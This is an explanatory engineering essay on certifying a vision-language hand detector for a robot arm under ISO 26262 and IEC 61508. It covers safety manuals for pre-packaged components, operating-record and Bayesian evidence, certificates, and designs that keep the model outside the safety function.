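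The definition of an observable incident causes a more serious problem. An observable incident is a failure that the candidate caused, that somebody reported to the manufacturer, and that could violate a safety goal (a top-level safety requirement for the vehicle). This definition works tolerably for a brake controller because drivers notice when brakes behave strangely, garages examine the parts, and the manufacturer can judge each report against a safety goal.

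Few chat users would report that the model missed a hand in an image, and the publisher has no safety goal against which to judge such a report. Clause 14 partly addresses this by requiring meaningful field monitoring, so an assessor should ask how a report of a missed hand would have reached the publisher before accepting any incident count.

As another safeguard, the clause counts only copies running in vehicles, and each only after it has been observed for longer than a vehicle's average operating time in a year. A robot maker borrowing the method would sensibly replace "vehicle" with "robot cell". None of the chat record would then count, while each of 200 packing cells running the same frozen network could begin to count after a year of ordinary work.

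### The third edition

ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. Its catalogue lists *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (ISO, 2018) as "to be revised". ISO confirmed Part 6 (ISO, 2018), on software, in November 2024 and lists a successor in development. Neither catalogue entry describes changes to clauses 12 or 14, so the arm's maker has to work from the 2018 text for now.

A maker planning to sell a product for many years should watch whether the new Part 8 adopts the classification in ISO/PAS 8926. If it does, a VLM rated P3 and C3 would fall under "not recommended" in the standard itself, and a publisher's training records would become more valuable to anyone who wants to reuse its model.

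## Supplying the model as a safety element out of context

So far the arm's maker has had to build the safety case for somebody else's model without knowing how its publisher trained it. When a supplier provides the model as a safety element out of context (SEooC), the supplier does much of that work in advance for an assumed use, and any integrator who meets the stated conditions can rely on the result.

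A VLM supplied as a safety element out of context (SEooC) gets no credit for past use, however widespread, because credit depends on how the supplier developed it for the assumed use. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the guideline that forms Part 10 of ISO 26262, covers SEooCs in clause 9, which ends with a software example, and works through a proven-in-use argument in clause 10.

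### The steps in ISO 26262

A carmaker normally starts from a known vehicle, analyses its hazards and assigns an ASIL to each safety goal. An SEooC supplier has no vehicle to analyse. According to Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, the supplier instead assumes hazards and safety goals, picks the ASIL that plausible uses would need, and then derives the safety requirements for its own element.

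The supplier develops the element using the methods required for the chosen ASIL, much as if a carmaker had ordered it. The supplier can't do work that needs a complete vehicle, such as final validation on the road. ISO 26262 lets it omit such steps if it lists and justifies each omission and explains how safety will be preserved. The carmaker has to do the omitted work later.

Next the supplier publishes a safety manual. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, a guide to ISO 26262 for software developers, describes the manual's two main lists. The assumed safety requirements state what the element does, and the assumptions of use state what the integrator has to provide. Eclipse SCORE's *Safety Manual Template* gives a sample assumption of use for a module that reads data files, under which the user must supply text uncorrupted by hardware faults or by software without a safety rating. An integrator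 can check this requirement, and the project's own storage function meets it.

The integrator compares the assumed requirements with those of the actual product and shows that every assumption of use holds. It also has to cover any safety requirement that the element doesn't meet. Until then, the element's ASIL is only a target. Intertek says, without giving figures, that most integration problems with SEooCs come from violated assumptions rather than technical failures. The loss of Ariane 5 fits this description. If the guidance unit had come with a stated limit on horizontal velocity, engineers would have had a reason to check the new trajectory against it.

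When the supplier's assumptions don't match the integrator's product, the integrator starts a formal change process. According to Embitel, a vendor of automotive engineering services, the integrator can accept the difference if it leaves the safety goals intact, change the design of the product, or have the supplier change the element. ZVEI also mentions adding safety measures around the element, or concluding that it is unsuitable.

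### Compliant items under IEC 61508

SEooC is an ISO 26262 term, but the arm falls under IEC 61508. The IEC 61508 counterpart is the compliant item, an element for which a supplier claims conformity with clauses of the standard. The supplier must deliver a safety manual with the item. Annex D of Part 3 sets out what a software safety manual must contain (IEC, 2010). The annex is binding and remains so in the 2025 draft of the new edition, which includes a clause on justifying the manual's claims.

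According to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), an element with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply with IEC 61508, which doesn't require a certificate. For software, the manual covers the specification, interfaces, run-time environment, computing resources, installation and compatibility. It also lists the developers' assumptions and describes the safe state, meaning what the software does when certain things go wrong.

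Hardware manuals list failure modes and their rates, but software manuals normally don't, because ordinary software either meets its specification or contains a fault. The publisher of a VLM would have to list them, because a network that runs exactly as trained still fails to detect some hands.

The publisher would also need to give separate error rates for missed hands and false alarms. As The 61508 Association points out for hardware, nobody can class a failure mode as safe or dangerous until the application is known. At the parcel bin, a false alarm only stops the arm. But a robot that passes tools to people might open its gripper whenever it detects a hand, so a false alarm would make it drop the tool, perhaps on somebody's foot.

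A robot maker could also reuse a finished SEooC from the car industry. Intertek considers this possible if the integrator rechecks the assumptions, recalculates the safety figures under the new standard and rewrites the safety case. A car's pedestrian detector would probably fail the recheck of assumptions for the arm, because it assumes whole people many metres away, while the arm's camera sees half a glove behind a box.

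### A draft package for the parcel bin

Suppose a publisher wants to offer its VLM as a hand detector for robot arms that share a bin with a worker. It might begin by requiring the model to report any hand within 0.5 metres of the gripper within 100 milliseconds, and to miss fewer than one in N hands.

The first difficulty is distance, which the model would have to estimate because an ordinary photograph doesn't record it. The publisher could instead promise that the model will report any hand inside a marked area of the picture. The integrator would then have to mark an area that covers everything within half a metre of the gripper's path. This gives the geometric work to the company that knows where the camera and the arm are.

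The publisher can only promise the 100 milliseconds from when the model receives a frame. If a hand enters just after one frame, the camera won't capture it until the next, up to 167 milliseconds later at six frames a second. The worst case is then 267 milliseconds, but the arm's specification allows only 200.

The integrator could raise the frame rate to ten frames a second, but that would use up the whole 200 milliseconds and leave nothing for the camera and the cables. It could also slow the arm near the worker, which changes the product. If the hand and the gripper approach each other at 1.5 metres a second, they cover 40 centimetres in 267 milliseconds and leave the arm 10 centimetres to brake. At half that speed, the arm would have 30 centimetres. Or the integrator could ask the publisher for a smaller, faster model, which the publisher would have to test again from the beginning.

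The table shows what a draft manual might contain. The figures are invented for the example.

| Part of the manual | Draft entry | Could a VLM publisher support it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed system | One fixed arm, one shared bin, a camera overhead, SIL 2; the arm stops on any answer except "no hand" | Yes, because the publisher is free to choose it |
| Response time | An answer within 100 ms of receiving a frame, on a named computer | Yes, by measurement, if the model is small enough |
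| Detection | Misses fewer than one reach in 10,000 in the marked area | Only after new tests |
| Frames it can't judge | Answers "unclear" | Only in simple cases, such as a dark or frozen picture |
| Assumptions of use | Hands at least 40 pixels wide, stated light levels, at least ten frames a second, a fixed question, unchanged weights | Yes, although tests have to show that the list is long enough |
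| Declared limits | Glove types not tested, hands under parcels, heads and elbows, printed text in view | Only for weaknesses that tests have found |
| Development evidence | Training data and methods suitable for SIL 2 | No |
| Support | Notice of faults, and the same version for the life of the product | Yes |

To support the detection entry at 95% confidence, the publisher would need about 30,000 independent reaches without a miss. That is achievable, but it would not satisfy the arm's maker. At 20 reaches an hour, one miss in 10,000 comes to 2 × 10⁻³ dangerous failures an hour, 2,000 times the upper limit for SIL 2. An integrator who read the entry would know that the model needs another protective device. To make that device unnecessary, the publisher would need 600 million reaches without a miss.

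Precise-looking figures could also mislead the integrator. The 61508 Association objects to quoting equipment failure rates to two or three decimal places, noting that engineers can predict them only to within a factor of about ten. The same objection would apply to a detection rate of 99.973% measured on one set of photographs.

### What general-purpose training leaves out

The table's plain "no" concerns development. An SEooC supplier starts from a safety requirement and bases the design, reviews and tests on it. The publisher of a general-purpose VLM had no such requirement for hands, so it had no reason to check whether the training pictures included enough gloves or whether the captions mentioned them. A caption such as "boxes in a warehouse" on a picture that included a hand would have taught the model that leaving out the hand is acceptable.

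The publisher can write the requirement now, fine-tune the model on pictures of shared bins, and test the result. It would be better placed than the arm's maker because it has the training records and can change the model. But only the fine-tuning and testing would be SEooC development. The pretrained part would still be existing software, which the publisher would have to justify by one of the routes for reuse, such as component qualification.

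Even a supplier that started development from scratch would lack a complete specification, as in component qualification. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) nevertheless suggests the SEooC procedure as a possible way to organise the development of a perception system while the rest of the car is unknown. This suggestion concerns how companies divide the work and does not solve the specification problem.

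*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mobile robot that must not collide with a person. The engineer can easily turn this requirement into a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly. No such rule exists for the pixels of a camera image. The requirement has to refer to the scene itself ("a hand is in the marked area"), and somebody has to label pictures to find out whether the model meets it.

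The entry for frames that the model can't judge is also a problem because neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence. A publisher therefore can't rely on simply converting a low confidence score into "unclear". A program that rejects dark or frozen pictures won't reject a sharp, well-lit picture of a kind of glove that the model misses.

An assumption of use that all frames must resemble the training data would be a poor way to cover this. The integrator usually couldn't check it, because publishers of large VLMs rarely disclose that data in full, and Ferreira and colleagues argue that an input can be unfamiliar but safe, or familiar but dangerous. Assumptions about light level and hand size in pixels are better because an integrator can measure both, but they don't cover everything that matters. In the survey's example, a pedestrian detector trained in summer has to detect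 people in winter clothes.

#### Functions that nobody needs

An SEooC often contains functions that a particular integrator doesn't want. ZVEI suggests ways to show that they stay inactive, such as making sure the application calls only the functions it needs, with the right parameters. The arm's software can likewise always ask the model the same question, but it can't stop the model from reading parcel labels, so the draft lists printed text among the declared limits. That limit isn't practical for a parcel bin, so the publisher would have to test the model on labelled parcels and drop the limit if the results allowed it.

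#### Backbones without a defined output

The draft works only because the VLM answers a question in words. When an action module reads the backbone's internal activations instead, nobody has defined what those values should be when a hand is present, so the backbone's publisher cannot give an integrator a specification to test. The supplier of a temperature sensor, by contrast, can state that an output of 215 means 21.5 °C, and an integrator can check that with a thermometer.

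A publisher could give the activations a meaning by adding a small classifier that reads them and outputs "hand" or "no hand". The safety requirement would then apply to the backbone and classifier together, and a policy could use the same backbone to control the robot's movements. Every change to the backbone would require retesting the classifier.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended that the standard allow machine learning only in individual components, because end-to-end learning rules out most techniques for system safety. A complete policy that turns camera images directly into movements has no intermediate step where an engineer could require, for example, that a hand has been detected.

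The publisher must also be willing to supply the model as a safety element. Google DeepMind's terms for Gemini Robotics ER 2 prohibit safety-critical use, whereas a safety element out of context is developed for such use under assumed safety requirements. A company that sells one model for thousands of purposes has little commercial reason to promise a miss rate for one of them and accept the liability. It might do better to sell a small hand detector as a separate product.

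### From missed frames to collisions

The draft requirements concern frames and reaches, but the arm's SIL concerns dangerous failures per hour, so somebody has to connect the two. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observe in *The missing link* that published safety arguments for self-driving cars tend to leave this step out. One template they discuss includes sample claims that a car crashes at most 89 times per million miles and that its detector finds traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. The template doesn't show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

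Their "integration safety case" supplies the step for perception components. The engineer starts from a hazardous situation, such as a stopped car ahead, and works out which sequence of perception errors would cause a crash in it. The probability of such a crash is the product of three factors:

P(crash) = P(situation) × P(error sequence, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

The engineer puts an upper limit on each factor, multiplies the limits for each situation, adds up the results, and includes an allowance for situations that the hazard analysis missed. This divides the work well between two companies, because an integrator knows how often the situation arises and what happens after an error, while a supplier can measure how often the component makes the error.

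#### The stopped car

Salay and colleagues analysed the stopped-car example using PointPillars, a network that detects objects from lidar (laser distance) measurements ten times a second. Using physics and simulation, they found that a car travelling at up to 40 km/h could crash if its braking stopped for 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The car has a tracker, a program that keeps tracking an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. For a crash to happen, the detector therefore has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times during an approach of up to 55 frames.

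They measured the detector's miss rate on frames from a public set of driving recordings and treated crowded scenes separately because they expected more misses there. The last column assumes that misses in different frames are independent.

| Scene | Frames tested | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate (99% interval) | Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
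| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of driving in these recordings. Weighting the two rows by their shares gives a limit of about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Crowded scenes account for 89% of that limit, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them, because 67 crowded frames are too few to establish a low rate. More crowded test frames would probably have lowered the limit without any change to the detector.

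Multiplying by the frequency of the situation gives a final limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which would be a SIL 2 figure only if it were a rate per hour. At 36,000 frames an hour, it comes to about 8 × 10⁻³ crashes an hour, or one every 126 hours of driving. Salay and colleagues deliberately chose pessimistic inputs, assuming a stopped car at every intersection and a crash whenever the detector missed 14 frames. The example therefore demonstrates the method but doesn't support putting that car on the road. It also covers only one hazard and doesn't specify the allowance for the others.

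The independence assumption makes the limit too optimistic for some cars. Salay and colleagues accept the assumption for typical cars, but expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 were like that, those cars alone would contribute 10⁻³ per approach, ten times the calculated limit.

#### The same sum for the arm

For the arm, the situation is a reach into the bin, which occurs 20 times an hour. If the maker cautiously assumes that every undetected reach leads to an injury, the error sequence may occur in at most one reach in 200 million. Suppose the arm moves slowly enough for the network to have three frames to detect the hand. If misses were independent, the network could miss 0.17% of frames and still meet that limit, since 0.0017³ is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The publisher could demonstrate that rate in an afternoon by testing about 1,750 frames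 without a miss.

But misses on nearly identical frames tend to occur together. If the network missed a glove in all three frames of one reach in a million, the arm would exceed its limit 200-fold, and a 1,750-frame test would almost certainly not include such a glove. The safety manual therefore has to include the rate at which the model misses a hand throughout a whole reach, as the draft does. A per-frame rate is useful only with evidence about how misses cluster.

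The integration safety case has a practical advantage for a product that changes often, because its structure depends on the task and not on the component. When the publisher released a new version, the integrator could keep the hazard analysis and the test pictures and would have to replace only the measured miss rates. Rerunning the tests on a large model would take computing time but little engineering time, apart from checking the failures.

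The maker would still need its own allowance for overlooked hazards. For cars, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an American catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. A robot maker would need a similar list of the ways people get hurt at shared bins, including less obvious ones, such as when a worker leans in to read a label.

### Certificates for parts near the model

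Suppliers advertise certificates for many of the parts around the model. IEC leaves certification to independent bodies. The 61508 Association warns that anybody may issue a "certificate" in any form, covering as little as a few clauses of a standard. National accreditation bodies check some certifiers, which adds confidence but guarantees nothing. The Association also sees a trend towards separate certificates for software modules and compilers, so one product may come with several certificates from different certifiers.

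*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes one such certificate for a chip design. In 2025 Andes Technology announced that SGS-TÜV Saar had certified its D45-SE processor to ASIL D. Two cores run the same calculations in lockstep, a circuit compares their results, and the memory has error correction. These measures protect against random hardware failures. If a particle flips a bit in one core, the two results differ and the chip can report the fault. But if a neural network's weights lead it to wrongly answer "no hand", both cores will calculate that same answer and the circuit will detect no fault.

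The safety argument may or may not depend on the operating system. ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-related systems, uses the term "Safety Linux" for designs where it does and where Linux itself must be assessed. An inference runtime is the program that carries out a network's calculations. The table shows what a certificate for each layer could support in the arm, and a failure it would not rule out.

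| Certified part | What the certificate could support | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | The chip detects its own calculation errors | The chip correctly calculates a wrong answer |
| Operating system | Programs run on time and don't overwrite each other's memory | "No hand" arrives on time |
| Inference runtime | The program carries out the network's arithmetic as specified | The arithmetic is right, but the weights miss the glove |
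| Driver-assistance perception | The software detects named objects in stated road conditions | The arm's bin is outside those conditions |

All of these certificates would be useful to the arm's maker, who would otherwise need separate evidence for the parts of the safety case they cover. But a runtime's certification doesn't cover the model's weights, and a supplier's brochure may not make that clear. The maker can check which function and software version are certified. If a certificate lists a runtime but no model file or detection task, it doesn't cover hand detection.

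A certificate's value also depends on which parts of the standard it covers. The 61508 Association gives the example of a manufacturer that asks a certifier to assess a level sensor containing software but leave out Part 3, the software part. It says the certifier should refuse, because a certificate limited to the other parts would be worthless and possibly misleading. The same would apply to a "certified" camera unit containing a VLM if the certifier had assessed only the electronics.

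Some certifiers, including accredited ones, also issue certificates based on proven-in-use claims. The Association advises buyers to challenge both the manufacturer and the certifier about these certificates and to study the safety manual in detail. A VLM certificate based on hours of chat use would need this scrutiny more than most.

Anybody can issue a certificate, so one may exist for a VLM. To be useful at the bin, it would have to identify the exact weights and prompt, cover hand detection under stated conditions, and refer to a safety manual that gives a justified miss rate. A certificate for the publisher's general development process would not be enough.

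Researchers have begun publishing work on the arguments such a certificate would need. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers driving systems built on vision-language-action models, which output actions as a robot policy does, and uses SimLingo, a camera-only driving model, as its example. A safety case pattern is a reusable outline of claims and the evidence each one needs. The arm's maker could adapt such an outline, but would have to supply the evidence about hands, gloves and parcels from its own tests.

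## Building an operating record in robots

An assessor who rejects the chat record could still accept a record from robots doing the same job with the same model. Suppose the maker has installed 1,000 identical arms, each working two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year. Each arm runs for 4,000 hours a year, and the fleet for 4 × 10⁶ hours. The table shows how long fleets of different sizes need to reach the totals that the hours formula gives at 95% confidence.

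| Arms | Hours a year | SIL 1, no dangerous failure | SIL 2, no dangerous failure | SIL 2, one dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 × 10⁵ | 3.75 years | 37.5 years | 59 years |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10⁶ | 9 months | 7.5 years | 12 years |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10⁷ | 4 weeks | 9 months | 14 months |

With 1,000 arms, a maker could build the operating record for SIL 1 within an ordinary product schedule, but SIL 2 would require keeping the weights, the prompt and the processor unchanged for seven and a half years. Night-shift hours with no workers at the bin don't count toward the record.

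Comparable figures for robots that run VLM-based policies are hard to find. Developers usually publish the amount of training data and the share of tasks a policy completes. The 10,000 hours of robot data behind π0 are 1/3,000 of the SIL 2 total, and they were recorded for training rather than in service. Google's Mercedes-Benz pilot produced only a success rate, which cannot be converted into dangerous failures per hour.

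### The record of driverless cars

Automated cars probably have the longest operating record of any learned systems that move among people. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo runs more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities.

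Converting miles to hours requires an assumed speed. Strigini (2021) cites a RAND Corporation estimate that showing a car is about as safe as a human driver in terms of deaths would take 275 million miles, or 12.5 years of non-stop driving by 100 cars at 25 miles an hour. At that speed Waymo's total comes to about 11 million hours, which would be enough for SIL 1 if nothing had gone wrong but is only about a third of the 3 × 10⁷ hours needed for SIL 2. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports a current pace of 50 million miles a quarter, at which the company would need over two more years to reach the SIL 2 total.

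The record also includes crashes. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, compared with 2.34 for human drivers in the same areas. That comes to about 180 crashes, or one every 59,000 hours. The SIL 2 limit is one dangerous failure per million hours. The two rates measure different things, because Waymo counts every injury crash, whoever caused it, while a SIL covers a single safety function. Still, a car can be much safer than a human driver without coming near a SIL 2 rate.

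Waymo calculated the comparison itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, independently studied 50 million of the miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. In Austin, however, the robotaxis' overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, so a fleet's average may not hold everywhere it operates.

Waymo's record differs from a proven-in-use claim mainly because of software updates. Its total pools all driverless trips since 2019, and the company has almost certainly changed its software in that time. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway trips in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites. The pooled record is good evidence about a company that keeps improving its cars, which is what city officials want to know when deciding whether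 to admit them, but it is weaker evidence about the version on the road today. A version that ran the whole fleet for three months would collect about two million hours, less than the SIL 1 total.

### Running the model without authority

The maker can start collecting evidence before anyone relies on the model. The arm keeps its safety-rated laser scanner, which stops the drives as before. The VLM receives every frame and answers the usual question about hands, but its answers only go to a log and don't affect the arm, so missing a hand doesn't cause an injury.

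Salako and Muhammad describe the requirements for such a log, using a driverless car's safety monitor as their example. The log must store each decision with the software version, the input and the conditions at the time. Someone must later determine the right answer by a rule fixed in advance, without looking at the monitor's score. They cite as a precedent an American field trial of connected cars, which recorded vehicle and sensor data ten times a second with synchronised video. Analysts then classified alerts as valid, false or missed.

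A monitor is harder to evaluate once it can control the machine. If it brakes the car and no accident follows, the analyst has to simulate what would have happened without the braking to judge whether it was necessary. A VLM that only writes to a log avoids this problem. The arm's requirement makes evaluation easier still, because it depends only on whether a hand was in the marked area.

Checking every reach by eye would take more than 50 people, because 1,000 arms at 20 reaches an hour produce 80 million reaches a year, and each check would take about five seconds. A light curtain on the worker's side of the bin would reduce the work, because parcels seldom enter from there. Reviewers could concentrate on the reaches where the curtain tripped and the model's output was "no hand", and check a random sample of the rest for hands the curtain missed.

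The log still differs from real use in some ways. The scanner stops the arm whenever a hand comes in, so the log contains few pictures of a hand beside a moving gripper, which would be common if the model controlled when the arm stopped. Workers might also reach in differently if they know the arm stops for everything than if they have learned that it usually keeps working around them.

### Testing on recorded reaches

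The log also gives the maker test pictures. A random sample of recorded reaches follows the arm's own operational profile, so the maker doesn't have to estimate how often gloves, shadows or half-hidden hands occur. For a test of this kind on stop signs, Kläs and colleagues allow a detector at most 148 misses in a random sample of 100,000 pictures if it is to meet their 0.2% limit with 99.99% confidence.

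Sampling alone does not shorten the wait for SIL 2, because the maker needs 600 million different reaches and the fleet still takes seven and a half years to produce them. It can save time after an update by letting the maker run the new version of the model on all the stored reaches in a few weeks, given enough computers, instead of waiting for workers to make them again.

This only works if the developers have kept those pictures out of training. A model will probably pass a test on a picture it has learned from, so a pass would be no evidence about the next worker's hand. The test also gradually loses its value if developers look at the misses, adjust the model and test again on the same pictures. The maker could give part of the log to the developers and lock the rest away for the assessor. The fleet has to keep adding to the locked part because gloves and parcels change.

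### Starting from a prior belief

The hours formula leaves out what the maker knew before operation began, but Bayesian inference can include it. The assessor assigns a prior probability to each possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities using the operating record. However, nobody can justify a complete prior, and if the record contains no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior the assessor chose.

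Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply conservative Bayesian inference, so the assessor needs only one statement: a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the rate p to be demonstrated. After T hours without a failure, even the least favourable prior that fits this statement gives a confidence that the rate is below p of at least

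C = θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT))

The first term stands for a good system and the second for a bad one. In the worst case, a good system only just meets the goal and a bad one only just misses p, which makes them as hard to tell apart as the assessor's statement allows. For 95% confidence the formula gives

T = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

For the arm, let p be 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour and ε be 10⁻⁸. The number of hours then depends on the prior confidence.

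| Prior confidence in the goal | Hours without a failure | Time for 1,000 arms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.3 × 10⁶ | 2.1 years |
| 70% | 2.3 × 10⁷ | 5.8 years |
| 50% | 3.3 × 10⁷ | 8.2 years |
| 10% | 5.7 × 10⁷ | 14 years |
| Hours formula, no prior | 3.0 × 10⁷ | 7.5 years |

A strong prior belief shortens the required operating time by more than five years. A modest one saves no time, and if the belief is below about 56%, the assessor requires more hours than the ordinary formula does.

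This method also requires a longer operating record after a failure. In an example about road deaths, Zhao and colleagues need 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile after one death, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. An assessor who allowed that a good system might almost never fail has to treat a failure as strong evidence that the system is bad. They also warn that no single prior is the worst case for every question, because a prior that is cautious about an upper limit on the failure rate can be too optimistic about the average rate.

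#### Whether web use could supply the prior

In driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues expect the 90% to come mostly from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by ordinary methods, and from the history of similar systems that passed similar checks. A VLM has no such subsystem, so web use would have to justify the belief that the model misses no more than one reach in two billion, the equivalent of 10⁻⁸ an hour at 20 reaches an hour. A sample of 10,000 close views from chat with no misses supports an upper limit of about three misses in 10,000, which is 600,000 times too high.

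Web use could justify a prior for a weaker target, such as showing that the model misses fewer than one reach in 1,000. Suppose the maker takes the chat figure of three in 10,000 as its goal. If it is 90% confident before testing that the model meets that goal, the test needs about 1,070 reaches instead of 3,000. If it is only 70% confident, because chat pictures show few moving gloves from above, the saving disappears. But 1,000 arms make 3,000 reaches in nine minutes, so the prior from web use is believable only for targets the maker could easily test without it.

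The maker might instead treat chat as an earlier context and carry its record over. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, do this for a driverless car that has worked through a winter and now faces a summer. The assessor has to state how confident they are that the new context is no worse than the old one. Their example uses 90%, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Even then, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. A move from chat to the parcel bin instead goes from mostly easy pictures to mostly difficult ones, so an assessor has no reason to grant the 90%.

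#### Carrying a record across an update

The same reasoning applies to new versions of a model. Zhao and colleagues suppose that an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The number of miles the new version needs to support the same claim depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no miles. It needs about 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million at 80%.

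The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the old version's assessment started with 90% confidence that it met its engineering goal, while the new version's starts with only the weaker belief that it is no worse than the old one. A very long clean record for the old version can even raise the requirement. Such a record makes it unlikely that both versions are bad, but the old one may have been nearly perfect and the update may have made it worse, which only miles with the new version can test.

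So the maker would gain a lot from evidence that an update does no harm. The obvious way to get it is to replay the locked recordings on both versions. This can expose a new version that is clearly worse, but it cannot show that both versions miss one reach in 200 million.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, suggest starting on a small scale before the full evidence exists and expanding as operation without mishaps builds confidence, so that the risk stays acceptable at every stage. The arm's maker could first let the model slow the arm while the scanner stays active, and later let it mute the scanner at speeds and forces too low to injure anyone, if the risk assessment supports this. But the extra confidence comes from hours of operation with the same model, so frequent updates would keep the fleet at an early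 stage.

### Leaving the model out of the safety function

The maker can avoid a proven-in-use claim by leaving the safety function to the laser scanner. The VLM may then make the robot more cautious than the scanner requires but never less, for instance by slowing the arm when it detects a hand approaching. On Morikawa and Matsubara's rough scale, a separate monitor was somewhat more trouble than proven in use, but their scores assumed that a maker could get a usable operating record.

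If each reach stops the arm for ten seconds, 20 reaches an hour take up a little over three minutes of its working time. Parcels that slide into the scanner's field could stop it for far longer. A maker should measure this lost time before spending years on a record, since a better chute might solve much of the problem.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes a more integrated design called FEARL. A large controller built on pretrained models reads the camera images and the instruction. It passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small safety module, which is a network with two layers of 32 units. The safety module also receives readings from simple sensors, such as laser distances or the robot's position, and chooses the final movement.

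The module is small enough for a program to check its behaviour over whole regions of possible inputs. The checks cover every list of numbers that the controller could send, so the certificate doesn't depend on whether the large model interprets the scene correctly or on that model's history of use, in chat or elsewhere. In regions that the program can't certify, a shield checks each movement while the robot runs and replaces any that would break a rule.

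Corsi and colleagues tested the design in simulation on a simple two-dimensional task, an indoor wheeled robot and an outdoor four-legged one. One of the indoor versions used SmolVLA, a ready-made vision-language-action policy.

| Task | Inputs certified | Tasks completed without shield | Tasks completed with shield | Rule violations without shield | Rule violations with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
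| Two-dimensional test | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% |

The shield lowered the robots' task completion rate by about two percentage points in two cases and by 12 points with SmolVLA, although it changed only 1.13% of that robot's movements. A safe replacement movement may not be useful, and a few bad replacements can presumably ruin a whole trip. The drop with SmolVLA matters to robot makers because SmolVLA is the version most like the policies they would buy.

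On a real indoor robot, the team ran 18 trips with the shield and had no collisions. Without the shield, 27.8% of trips ended in a collision, and the success rate was 61.1% either way. No collisions in 18 trips is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%. The certificate is also limited because the checking program samples the inputs, and the team set it to accept that up to 0.5% of a certified region might be unsafe. That figure is a share of possible inputs, so it can't be compared with a SIL. The robots chose from only three or four movements, such as forward and turn left, while a robot arm has many more.

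FEARL covers only hazards that the simple sensors can measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass too near the edge of a table, a hazard that a robot can recognise only from the picture. Telling a hand from a parcel is a similar case.

In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make more use of cameras without using the language model while the robot is running. The language model reads the machinery standard at the design stage and helps engineers turn it into a rule. Under this rule, the robot's distance from a person must exceed the sum of the distance the two could close during the system's reaction time and one and a half times the robot's longest braking distance. Engineers check the rule, and two small computers then apply it in parallel, so protection continues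 if one fails. The design aims for PL d.

The rule is easy to review, but it relies on a distance from a neural network that finds people in camera images, and two computers running the same network will tend to miss the same hand. The language model is no longer part of the safety function, but the maker still needs evidence about the detector. A small detector trained for one kind of bin would at least be easier to freeze, document and test than a general-purpose VLM, and its maker could start the same kind of log on the first day.
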